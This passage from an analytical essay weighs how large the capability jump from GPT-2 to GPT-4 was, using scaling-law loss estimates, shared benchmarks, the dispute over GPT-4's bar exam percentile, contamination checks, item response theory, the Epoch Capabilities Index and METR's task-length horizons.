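Aschenbrenner thought unhobbling matched the other two gains in size, but he left it out because he found it hard to put on the same scale. The survey's 5x to 30x, or about 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs, is similar to his 1 to 2 OOMs for algorithmic efficiency but far below his 3.5 to 4 OOMs for physical compute. Only the InstructGPT preference figure, at 3.6 OOMs, is as large as the growth in physical compute.

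Adding the gains anyway gives a total that changes with the test:

| Measure of the post-training gain | Gain in OOMs | Total with Aschenbrenner's 4.5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 0 | 4.5 to 6 |
| The 5x to 30x from the survey | 0.7 to 1.5 | 5.2 to 7.5 |
| Raters' preference for InstructGPT | 3.6 | 8.1 to 9.6 |

The middle row covers one technique at a time, but GPT-4's users had several. Davidson's team suspects that each further technique adds less on the same task, though they had too little data to measure how much less. Multiplying the individual gains would therefore probably overstate the combined gain. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a follow-up, estimates how such gains build up over the years but warns that it contains a lot of guesswork.

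Adding the gains can also count one improvement twice, because the 6x and 16x yearly rates of algorithmic efficiency already include some post-training. The same work can fall into either category depending on when a developer does it. Davidson's team counts Google's fine-tuning of PaLM on carefully cleaned scientific papers as a post-training technique, though it took about 10% as much compute as pretraining. If Google had put the same papers into the pretraining text, the gain would have counted as algorithmic efficiency. Similarly, Aschenbrenner counts longer context, the amount of text a model can take in at once, as unhobbling, but calls it "effectively a large compute efficiency gain". Context length grew from about 2,000 tokens for GPT-3 to 32,000 for GPT-4.

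Another objection is that a technique that helps GPT-4 a great deal may do almost nothing for a model as weak as GPT-2. Worked examples in the prompt helped the smaller GPT-3 models little, chain-of-thought prompting usually helps large models more, and small models struggled to learn to use tools. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could remove offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback. At 1.3 billion parameters, GPT-3 succeeded 1.1% of the time and InstructGPT 2.5%. At 175 billion, they succeeded 38.5% and 35.6% of the time. Instruction training made little difference at either size, and only the large models could use the feedback.

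If gains depend on scale in this way, part of what looks like progress in post-training comes from the larger base model. GPT-2 with every post-training technique available in 2023 might still have completed none of METR's tasks. Nobody can then cleanly divide GPT-4's advantage between pretraining and later work, because the later work needed the pretraining to have any effect.

The compute-equivalent gain is also meaningless for such tasks, because it requires a plain model that matches the improved one. Davidson and colleagues point out that no plain language model, however large, can browse the web or run code, so they gave no figure for many agent programs.

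Some techniques also use extra compute when the model is run instead of during training. Checking 100 candidate answers to each math problem and submitting the best had a gain of more than 26x, but used about 200 times as much compute per answer, which a total of training compute leaves out.

Aschenbrenner was therefore right to keep these gains out of the 4.5 to 6 OOMs. But his description of GPT-4 as a smart high-schooler relies on what the post-trained assistant could do, including writing and debugging code, while his description of GPT-2 is of a base model. Comparing that difference in ability with the growth in effective compute alone attributes some of the gains from post-training to pretraining, and so overstates how much ability each OOM added.

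## Next-word prediction error as a measure of the gap

Loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token, is the most direct measure of what pretraining achieves. Unlike exam scores or users' preferences, a base model's loss does not depend on post-training or tools, and researchers can calculate it for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per word

A model's loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Researchers average the loss over a long test text. The loss is in bits if they use base-2 logarithms and in nats if they use natural logarithms (1 bit is about 0.69 nats).

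Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 25%. The losses are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, an average of 2 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss in bits, or e raised to the average loss in nats, so here it is 4. The model did as well as if it had narrowed each token down to four equally likely candidates.

Halving the perplexity reduces the loss by exactly one bit per token. If perplexity falls from 20 to 10, the model's typical probability for the actual token doubles from 5% to 10%, and its probability for a whole 100-token passage rises by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. But the loss falls by only 23%, from 4.32 bits to 3.32, so the same result can be described as perplexity halving or loss falling by about a quarter.

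Tokens vary in length from one model to another, so a loss per token isn't a fair basis for comparing models that split text differently. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, the paper that introduced the text collection of that name, convert to bits per byte of text instead:

Bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × loss in nats per token ÷ 0.693

A loss of 2 nats per token is 0.72 bits per byte if tokens average four bytes, but 0.58 if they average five. Bits per word is calculated the same way, using words instead of bytes.

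### The power law

The standard formula relating loss to compute comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the OpenAI study whose advice on model size the Chinchilla rule later replaced. The team trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on an enlarged version of GPT-2's training text. With enough text and the best model size for each budget, the loss followed

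Loss in nats per token = (2.7 × 10^28 ÷ training compute in FLOP)^0.05

The large constant depends on the vocabulary and on how the tokenizer splits text, and the team attached no fundamental meaning to it. The exponent determines the proportional fall in loss. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(-0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Four OOMs cut it by 37%, and halving it takes 6 OOMs, the top of Aschenbrenner's range for effective compute.

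Brown and colleagues extended the trend by two more orders of magnitude with GPT-3 and saw only a slight departure from it, if any. Ho and colleagues, whose data came mostly from other laboratories, also found an exponent of about 1/20, but they found that the published scaling laws diverge strongly above 10^22 FLOP, far below GPT-4's compute.

One reason for the divergence is that the loss can't fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. No model can be sure, for example, which name a novelist will give a character. Many researchers therefore add a constant floor to the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends treating any such formula as a local description of the data, because the slope can differ between ranges of compute.

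The height of the floor is hard to determine. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) fitted two formulas to the losses of models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, which were trained to compare optimizers. One power law with a floor put the floor at 1.05 nats. The sum of two power laws put it at 0.11 nats and fitted the data better, though both fits were very close. The table extends these formulas, and Kaplan's, to the central compute estimates for GPT-2 and GPT-4, which are 3.7 OOMs apart.

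| Formula | Loss at GPT-2's compute (nats) | Loss at GPT-4's compute (nats) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, no floor | 2.19 | 1.43 | 35% |
| Ferbach and colleagues, floor of 1.05 | 2.33 | 1.73 | 26% |
| Ferbach and colleagues, two power laws, floor of 0.11 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 23% |

Only the last column can be compared between rows, because the two teams used different test text. Ferbach's largest run used about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, so the GPT-4 column extrapolates those fits to more than 25,000 times that compute. All the formulas also assume that no training text is repeated, whereas GPT-2 probably went over the same text dozens of times. As a rough guide, the growth in physical compute alone would have cut the loss by between a quarter and a third and roughly halved the perplexity.

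### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss

OpenAI tested a formula of this kind when it trained GPT-4. It could do a run that large only once, so it couldn't tune the settings by trial and error at full size and needed small runs to be a reliable guide. It trained smaller models with the same methodology, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the formula L = aC^b + c to their results, where C is compute and c is the floor. Shortly after the main run began, it extended the curve to GPT-4's compute without using any partial results from that run.

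The test text was OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training set. The GPT-4 Technical Report plots a curve fitted to the smaller models' losses, and GPT-4 falls almost exactly on it. A forecast that holds over four orders of magnitude of compute is strong evidence that loss depends on compute in a regular way when the methods stay fixed.

OpenAI did not publish the values behind the points or the fitted a, b and c. On the chart, GPT-4's loss is a little over 1 bit per word. Based on Kaplan's exponent, a model trained with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute would have a loss about 1.6 times as high. If GPT-4's loss is 1.2 bits per word, the smaller model's would be about 1.9, and its typical probability for the actual next word would be 27%, compared with 44% for GPT-4. Kaplan's exponent comes from a different fit, and OpenAI's fitted curve may bend differently.

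A ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute is about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or half the central estimate for GPT-2, so the left-hand part of the chart covers models with GPT-2's compute or less. All the models used GPT-4's methods, so the chart shows the effect of physical compute but not of algorithmic efficiency.

GPT-2's loss would be above the curve. If the methods of 2022 were 10 to 100 times more efficient than GPT-2's, GPT-2 would only match a model trained by the newer methods with a tenth to a hundredth of its compute. By Kaplan's exponent, its loss would be 1.7 to 1.9 times GPT-4's, compared with 1.5 times for a model with GPT-2's compute and GPT-4's methods. The difference would probably be larger on code, because GPT-2's training text contained little of it.

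### Why the published losses don't line up

OpenAI has published losses for all three models, but it measured GPT-4's on private code, so nobody outside the company can run GPT-2 on the same data. GPT-4 also has a different tokenizer with a larger vocabulary, so the models' losses per token would not be comparable even on the same text.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are easier to compare because they split text in the same way. Brown and colleagues reported a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3 on Penn Treebank, against 35.8 for GPT-2. They left out the other standard tests that OpenAI had used for GPT-2, four of which were made from Wikipedia, because GPT-3's training data contained most or all of the text. A model can score well on text it has already seen by partly memorizing it. Penn Treebank avoided this problem because it predates the modern internet.

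Gao and colleagues ran both models on the Pile, scoring each document separately. Most researchers instead join the documents into one long text, and this choice also changes the score. The table shows some of the Pile results alongside those for Penn Treebank. The last column gives the extra compute that would explain the fall in loss, calculated with Kaplan's exponent.

| Test text | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Fall in loss | Implied growth in compute |
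|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (perplexity) | 35.8 | 20.5 | 16% | 30x |
| Film and TV subtitles (bits per byte) | 1.11 | 0.91 | 18% | 50x |
| The whole Pile (bits per byte) | 1.05 | 0.72 | 31% | 1,900x |
| Code from GitHub (bits per byte) | 1.65 | 0.56 | 66% | 2 billion x |

GPT-3 actually used about 75 times GPT-2's compute. The implied figures are so far apart partly because the exponent, 1/20, is small. Converting a ratio of losses into a ratio of compute means raising it to the 20th power, so even a 1% difference in loss corresponds to 22% more compute.

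The rest of the spread comes from how closely the test text resembles each model's training text. To check the effect of training text, Gao and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 gigabytes of the Pile, which includes code. It scored 0.56 bits per byte on the GitHub portion, the same as the far larger GPT-3. On the Pile as a whole it did much worse, scoring 0.94 against GPT-3's 0.72. The gap in loss between two GPT models therefore depends on the test text as well as the models. A fair comparison of GPT-2 and GPT-4 would measure loss per byte on the same text, absent from both training sets, and OpenAI would have to supply GPT-4's probabilities.

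### Small differences in loss, large differences in ability

If OpenAI did supply them and the loss turned out to be 40% lower, that figure would be hard to match with Aschenbrenner's description in *Situational Awareness*, where GPT-2 could barely count to five and GPT-4 solves difficult high-school math problems. *Measuring a Language Model* (2024), an introduction to these measures, says that perplexity tracks performance on other tasks in some settings but not all.

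A small improvement in prediction can lead to a large improvement on a task with many steps. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 97% of the time and cannot correct mistakes finishes the task 5% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Going from 97% to 99.9% lowers the loss by only 0.03 nats per step.

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding ability has the same structure. The company used HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work, and OpenAI found that, averaged over a group of problems,

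−log(pass rate) ≈ α ÷ C^k

where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, using models with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute or less. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The others did almost as well, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

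On this logarithmic scale, coding improves as smoothly as loss does, though the pass rate itself improves less smoothly. The table uses invented numbers in which −log(pass rate) halves with each OOM.

| Compute relative to GPT-4 | −ln(pass rate) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 1/100 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 1/10 | 1.15 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 56% |

Over the same three OOMs, Kaplan's formula predicts a modest, steady 29% fall in loss, while the model goes from nearly useless for programming to solving more than half the problems. OpenAI could not have predicted this from the loss forecast, because converting compute into a pass rate required a separate curve, fitted to the pass rates of small models.

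OpenAI could include a problem only if every small model solved it at least once in many attempts, since a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. This limits the forecast to skills that the small models already had in a weak form. Many of the differences people noticed between GPT-2 and GPT-4 are in tasks that GPT-2 might never complete, and these tasks have no curve to extrapolate.

OpenAI also found a skill that didn't improve steadily with scale. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking without being swayed by the outcome. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, even though the loss on ordinary text would have fallen throughout.

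A model can predict text better than people and still have much less general ability. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al.) compared people with language models on guessing the next token and on perplexity, using a public imitation of GPT-2's training text. People did consistently worse than GPT-2 Large, which is about half the size of the full GPT-2 and could not reliably answer simple questions. By this measure, OpenAI had passed human level before it trained GPT-3.

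## Benchmarks and exams taken by the three models

Claims about how far GPT-4 surpassed GPT-2 are usually based on benchmarks, because a model can predict text better than people do and still fail simple questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, usually scored by the percentage a model gets right. Measuring the jump requires a test that all the models took in the same format and that was neither far too hard nor far too easy for any of them.

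### The tests the models share

OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 and its report on GPT-4 share no benchmarks. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* before anyone had published HellaSwag, WinoGrande or MMLU, three of the tests OpenAI used for GPT-4.

MMLU is the best benchmark for comparing the three models, because other researchers ran the two earlier ones on it. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Many of the questions come from practice material for real exams. The researchers showed GPT-3 up to five questions with their answers, then a new question on the same subject, and took the letter from A to D that the model rated most probable as its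 answer.

| Test | Score from guessing | GPT-2 | Small GPT-3 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) | 25% | 32.4%, fine-tuned | 25.9%, few-shot (2.7 billion parameters) | 43.9%, few-shot | 86.4%, 5-shot |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 25% | not in its paper | 54.9%, zero-shot (1.3 billion) | 78.1%, zero-shot | 95.3%, 10-shot |
| DROP (passage questions with counting or arithmetic) | about 0 | not in its paper | 17.7, zero-shot (1.3 billion) | 27.5, zero-shot | 80.9, 3-shot |

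Ouyang and colleagues measured the GPT-3 scores on HellaSwag and DROP for comparison with InstructGPT. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 is a reasonable stand-in for GPT-2, which is about the same size. OpenAI used the base model for GPT-4's scores in this table, so post-training does not affect the comparison.

GPT-2's and GPT-3's MMLU scores are not directly comparable, because Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on other question-answering datasets and on MMLU's own practice questions, but did not fine-tune GPT-3. This kind of training raises MMLU scores a lot. UnifiedQA, a model fine-tuned on similar datasets, scored 48.9% with 11 billion parameters, more than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and a 60-million-parameter version scored 29.3%. GPT-2's 32.4% therefore doesn't mean that it knew more than the small GPT-3. With the few-shot prompt used for GPT-3, it would probably have scored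 about 25%, because even the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, trained with nearly six times GPT-2's compute, scored 26.0%.

On HellaSwag and DROP, GPT-4 had worked examples in its prompt and GPT-3 did not, which exaggerates the difference in their scores. On MMLU, adding worked examples raised GPT-3's score from about 37.7% to 43.9%.

LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage when the clue is at least 50 tokens back. GPT-2 got 63.2% with a filter that stopped it from answering with very common words, which rarely end a sentence, and 52.7% without the filter. OpenAI reported no GPT-4 score, so the benchmark can't be used to compare the two models.

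The other possible comparison uses puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-2 got 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, and GPT-4 got 87.5% on WinoGrande, a later test of the same skill with different questions. The Winograd set has only 273 questions, so the margin of error on GPT-2's score is about 5 percentage points either way.

### Floor and ceiling effects

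Three sizes of GPT-3, with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0% on MMLU. The largest had almost five times the training compute of the smallest, and the larger versions do better on easier tests such as HellaSwag. Their MMLU scores don't show this difference because all three performed at the level of random guessing.

This is a floor effect. A simple correction for guessing, for a test with four options, is

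Share of answers known = (score − 25%) ÷ 75%

By this formula, GPT-4 answered 82% of the MMLU questions without guessing, GPT-3 answered 25%, and the smallest GPT-3 answered about 1%. Luck typically moves a guesser's score on the 14,079 test questions by about 0.4 points, or 0.5 points after the correction. A model that can answer 1 question in 100 without guessing would therefore score about the same as one that can answer 1 in 10,000. GPT-2's MMLU score would be nearly the same whether GPT-3 could answer 25 times as many questions without guessing or thousands of times as many.

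People can score near the floor too. Hendrycks and colleagues found that untrained workers from an online marketplace answered 34.5% correctly, barely more than the fine-tuned GPT-2, though the two clearly did not have similar abilities in general.

HellaSwag has a ceiling effect. GPT-3.5 scored 85.5% and GPT-4 scored 95.3%, so no later model could repeat that 9.8-point gain. GPT-4's score of 86.4% on MMLU left a little more room, but it was already close to the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for experts, based partly on educated guesses.

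DROP comes closest to avoiding both problems, but a change in its prompt format makes the step to GPT-4 hard to interpret. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why it is hard to build a test that covers a wide range of ability. If all the questions are about equally difficult, the test is sensitive only to models near that level. If the difficulty varies widely, few questions suit any one model and the results are noisy. A single test for all three models would therefore need a very large number of questions, spanning the range from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

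### The same scores on two scales

Even a test without these problems would leave open how to express the gain. Percentage points are the obvious unit. The usual alternative is log-odds:

Log-odds = ln(share right ÷ share wrong)

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Each increase of 1 multiplies the number of right answers per wrong one by about 2.7. The scale has no top or bottom, so a model can always gain more. For HellaSwag, with the small GPT-3 in GPT-2's place:

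| Model | Score | Right answers per wrong one | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-3 (stand-in for GPT-2) | 54.9% | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3 | 78.1% | 3.6 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 20.3 | 3.01 |

The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was larger in percentage points (23 against 17), but the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger in log-odds (1.74 against 1.07). Each point adds more to the log-odds near the top of the scale, because the model has few errors left to eliminate. Going from 95.3% to 97.3% adds 0.58, while going from 54.9% to 56.9% adds 0.08.

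Whether each order of magnitude (OOM) of compute brings the same gain depends on the scale used to measure it. Physical compute rose about 135-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and about 67-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or 2.1 and 1.8 OOMs. Each OOM brought 11 percentage points in the first step and 9 in the second, which looks like diminishing returns. In log-odds, each OOM brought 0.5 and then 0.95, which looks like acceleration. The second gain also reflects better training methods and the worked examples in GPT-4's prompt, but correcting for those would not settle which scale to use.

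### What GPT-2 could do

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 leaves out some of the tests on which GPT-2 did worst, including summarizing news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For that test, Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after each article, let GPT-2 write 100 tokens, and kept the first three sentences. They scored the results with ROUGE, which counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person.

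| Method | Average ROUGE score |
|---|---|
| Best system built for the task | 32.75 |
| First three sentences of the article | 31.55 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without "TL;DR:" | 15.03 |

On summarization, GPT-2 scored 21, about two-thirds of the best system's score but only 0.4 points more than three sentences picked at random from the article. Its summaries resembled real ones, but they often confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash.

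GPT-2 correctly answered 4.1% of factual questions that people had typed into Google. Its English-to-French translations were slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual dictionary. It had seen hardly any French, though, because OpenAI had tried to remove non-English pages from its training data. On questions about a passage, it scored 55, compared with 89 for people, and the team suspected that it often used shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the text. Radford and colleagues concluded that, without further training, GPT-2 was far from usable in practice.

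The comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-4 is uneven because OpenAI judged them by different standards. With GPT-2, it was looking for early signs of skills the model had not been trained to have, and it counted a score above a trivial baseline as a success. By 2023, it was comparing GPT-4 with the best systems available and with human test-takers.

### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI tested the post-trained GPT-4 on recent public exam papers or practice tests it had bought. On multiple-choice sections, the model saw worked examples, then wrote an explanation before choosing a letter. Paid graders with relevant experience marked the essays. OpenAI then converted the marks into an overall score and a percentile, the share of human test-takers who did worse.

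| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (US lawyers) | 213 of 400 (10th) | 298 of 400 (90th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 43 of 150 (31st to 33rd) | 87 of 150 (99th to 100th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 of 5 (0 to 7th) | 4 of 5 (43rd to 59th) |
| AP Psychology | 5 of 5 (83rd to 100th) | 5 of 5 (83rd to 100th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th to 22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th to 22nd) |
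| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 36 of 150 (10th to 19th) | 30 of 150 (6th to 12th) |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

The AP exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, have only five grades. GPT-3.5 already had the top grade in psychology, so that exam could not measure any improvement in GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was well below the top grade in English literature, but GPT-4 did no better, and it did slightly worse than GPT-3.5 on the AMC 10. The bar exam result became the best known, and its rise of 80 percentile points was the largest.

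The exam results start at GPT-3.5. GPT-2 would have scored close to chance on the multiple-choice sections of most of these exams, and its essays would probably have earned almost nothing.

On a very hard exam, a low mark can still earn a high percentile. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on the text-only questions from the 2023 Joint Entrance Examination (JEE) Advanced, the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. GPT-4 got 49 of 229 marks, or 77 of 360 (21%) when scaled up to the full exam. About 70 marks was enough for the top 20% of applicants and 97 for the top 10%, which puts GPT-4 somewhere between the 80th and 90th percentiles.

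### The dispute over the bar exam

The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the Uniform Bar Exam, does not publish percentiles, so they have to be estimated from a chosen group of test-takers. OpenAI documented its sources for the other exams but not for this one. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) traced GPT-4's reported 90th percentile to a chart from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and they score much lower. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

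Martínez then compared the same score of 298 with other groups. He assumed that the scores of first-time test-takers follow a bell curve and estimated its center and width from official data. On the multiple-choice half, they averaged 143.8 out of 200, and GPT-4 got 158.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test-takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
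| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The paper's abstract gives about the 48th percentile, not the 45th, for the whole exam among those who passed. The last row is the relevant one for comparing GPT-4 with working lawyers, since people who fail don't become lawyers. It also shows that GPT-4's result came mostly from the multiple-choice half. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the essay marks because of how the original team had graded them. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a paper on training smaller models for the bar exam, lists further criticisms, including that the graders had no standard marking scheme and that the original team presented only GPT-4's best performances.

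Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, two of the researchers who ran the exam, rejected Martínez's conclusion. In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), they called the 90th percentile conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with test-takers from before the pandemic, which may have harmed law students' learning. Neither point addresses the objection about February test-takers. A July group from before the pandemic would have been a fairer comparison, and Martínez used one to arrive at the 68th percentile.

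The dispute is over the percentile. GPT-4 scored 85 points higher than GPT-3.5 whichever comparison group is used, and Martínez himself called this an impressive leap. But a jump measured in percentiles would depend on who else took the exam, and GPT-4 was about average among those who passed.

### Whether the models had seen the questions

Contamination, which occurs when a model's pretraining data includes a test and its answers, could inflate GPT-4's scores much more than GPT-2's. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text from links made before 2018, so it can't contain MMLU or HellaSwag. Most of GPT-4's training text runs up to September 2021, when both tests had been online for at least a year.

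To check whether the training text contained exam questions, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from both, then picked three random strings of 50 characters from each question. It treated a question as contaminated if any of those strings appeared in the training text. It scored each exam with and without the contaminated questions and reported the lower score.

OpenAI found no contamination in the bar exam, but found it in 39% of LSAT questions and in every question in GRE Writing, part of a graduate school admissions exam. Its effect was small and inconsistent. On the LSAT, GPT-4 got 64% of the contaminated questions right and 84% of the others, the opposite of what memorization would produce. On AP English Literature, it got 76% of the contaminated questions right and 60% of the others, but only ten of the 55 questions were uncontaminated. About a quarter of the problems in the HumanEval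 programming benchmark had matches in the training data, and removing them lowered GPT-4's score from 67.0% to 65.6%.

OpenAI's check for test questions in GPT-4's pretraining data has gaps, which the company acknowledged. It misses questions whose wording differs slightly in the training text, and it ignores the answers, so a match doesn't mean that GPT-4 had seen the solution. It didn't cover the post-training data, and outsiders can't repeat it without the training text. OpenAI also deliberately included some of the practice questions for GSM-8K, a test of grade-school math problems, in the pretraining data. GPT-4's 92% on that test therefore isn't comparable with the score of a model that saw examples only in its prompt.

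Radford and colleagues had made a similar check for GPT-2, looking for eight-word sequences that appeared in both a test and the training text. Removing the matching LAMBADA questions lowered GPT-2's score from 63.2% to 62.9%. For both models, contamination looks too small to explain much of the jump, but the evidence for GPT-4 comes only from the company that trained it.

### Putting different tests on one scale

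Psychologists faced the same problem with exams for people, since schoolchildren of different ages can't usefully take the same paper. They developed item response theory, which, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains, separates a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the test. One common version gives the chance of a correct answer as

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

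Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The log-odds of success are a(θ − b), so for any one question they rise linearly with ability.

The method can compare people or models that never took the same test, as long as other results connect them. Suppose a = 1 for three tests. An older model scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the middle one, and a newer model scores 73% on the middle test and 27% on the hard one. A score of 73% means an ability about 1 unit above the test's difficulty, and 27% means about 1 unit below it. If the older model's ability is 0, the easy test has a difficulty of −1 and the middle test of 1, so the newer model's ability is 2 and the hard test's difficulty is 3. The formula then predicts scores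 on the tests each model didn't take, 95% for the newer model on the easy test and 5% for the older model on the hard test.

In this example, only the middle test links the two models. If both had scored 0% or 100% on it, the gap between them could be any size.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to AI models, following Ho and colleagues' *Rosetta Stone* paper. It combines 41 benchmarks, treating each as a single item with its own difficulty and slope. A program estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, choosing the values that best fit the observed scores, so no one has to decide in advance which benchmarks are hard.

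The index has an arbitrary scale, which Epoch AI set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to receive an index score. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, though other things people care about may not rise in proportion. When the index launched, for instance, a 5-point gain corresponded to a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete.

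The index gets around the ceiling problem by linking easy and hard benchmarks on one scale, so the harder ones can still separate new models after the easier ones have saturated. Saturation tends to happen within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. Epoch AI's published series of record holders starts with GPT-4 at 125.8 in March 2023 and reaches 167 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That gain of about 41 points all came after the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The series gives no values for GPT-2 or GPT-3.

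A single number also hides differences between skills. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an attempt to put people on the same scale as the models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. No single ranking can fit both patterns, so the project switched to four separate scales. GPT-3 was also uneven, scoring 69% on MMLU's US foreign policy questions and 26% on its college chemistry questions. GPT-4's gains on exams ranged from none to enormous.

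### Extending the index back to GPT-2

Someone could add GPT-2 to the index, because its weights are public, but it would be hard to find benchmarks that measure its ability. On recent ones, such as collections of research-level math problems, GPT-2 would score zero, which is consistent with any low ability. Epoch AI notes that scores near 0% or 100% do little to separate models, since a wide range of index values gives nearly the same result. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU have the same problem near 25%, the score expected from guessing. GPT-2 could therefore meet the minimum of four benchmarks and still get an index value that meant very little.

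Older, easier tests would be the useful links, and Epoch AI has already added a set of them to the index. GPT-2 would probably score in the middle of the range on HellaSwag, as the small GPT-3 did. But GPT-4 and its successors score near the top, so models in between would have to connect them to GPT-2. GPT-3 is well suited to this because its scores, 78.1% on HellaSwag and 43.9% on MMLU, are both far from the extremes. OpenAI never released its weights, but Meta's OPT-175B, which is the same size and downloadable, could take its place.

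HellaSwag alone allows a crude version of the calculation. If the logistic formula holds for the whole test, differences in log-odds are proportional to differences in ability. Log-odds rose by 1.07 from the small GPT-3 to GPT-3 and by 1.74 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the first step was about 0.6 times as large as the second, or 0.7 times after correcting for guessing. On this estimate, the whole jump was 1.6 to 1.7 times the distance from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

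The estimate relies on a stand-in for GPT-2, one test on which GPT-4 scored near the maximum, and prompts that gave GPT-4 an advantage. With the same correction, the fine-tuned GPT-2's MMLU score gives a ratio of about 0.4. A GPT-2 score of exactly 25% would make the first step infinitely large. Converting any of these ratios into index points would also require a value for GPT-3.

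## The length of tasks each model can complete

No exam or benchmark gave informative scores for both GPT-2 and GPT-4, and the Epoch Capabilities Index has no published value for GPT-2. METR put both models on one scale by measuring a task's difficulty as the time a skilled human needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and estimated GPT-2's horizon at 2 seconds. METR's original estimate for GPT-4 was 5.4 minutes.

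METR's current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long a model spends working on it. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

### From timed people to a curve

METR's original collection had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 are from HCAST, a set of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning tasks, and take a person between 1 minute and 30 hours. Seven are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, each of which METR counts as eight hours. The other 66 take a person a few seconds.

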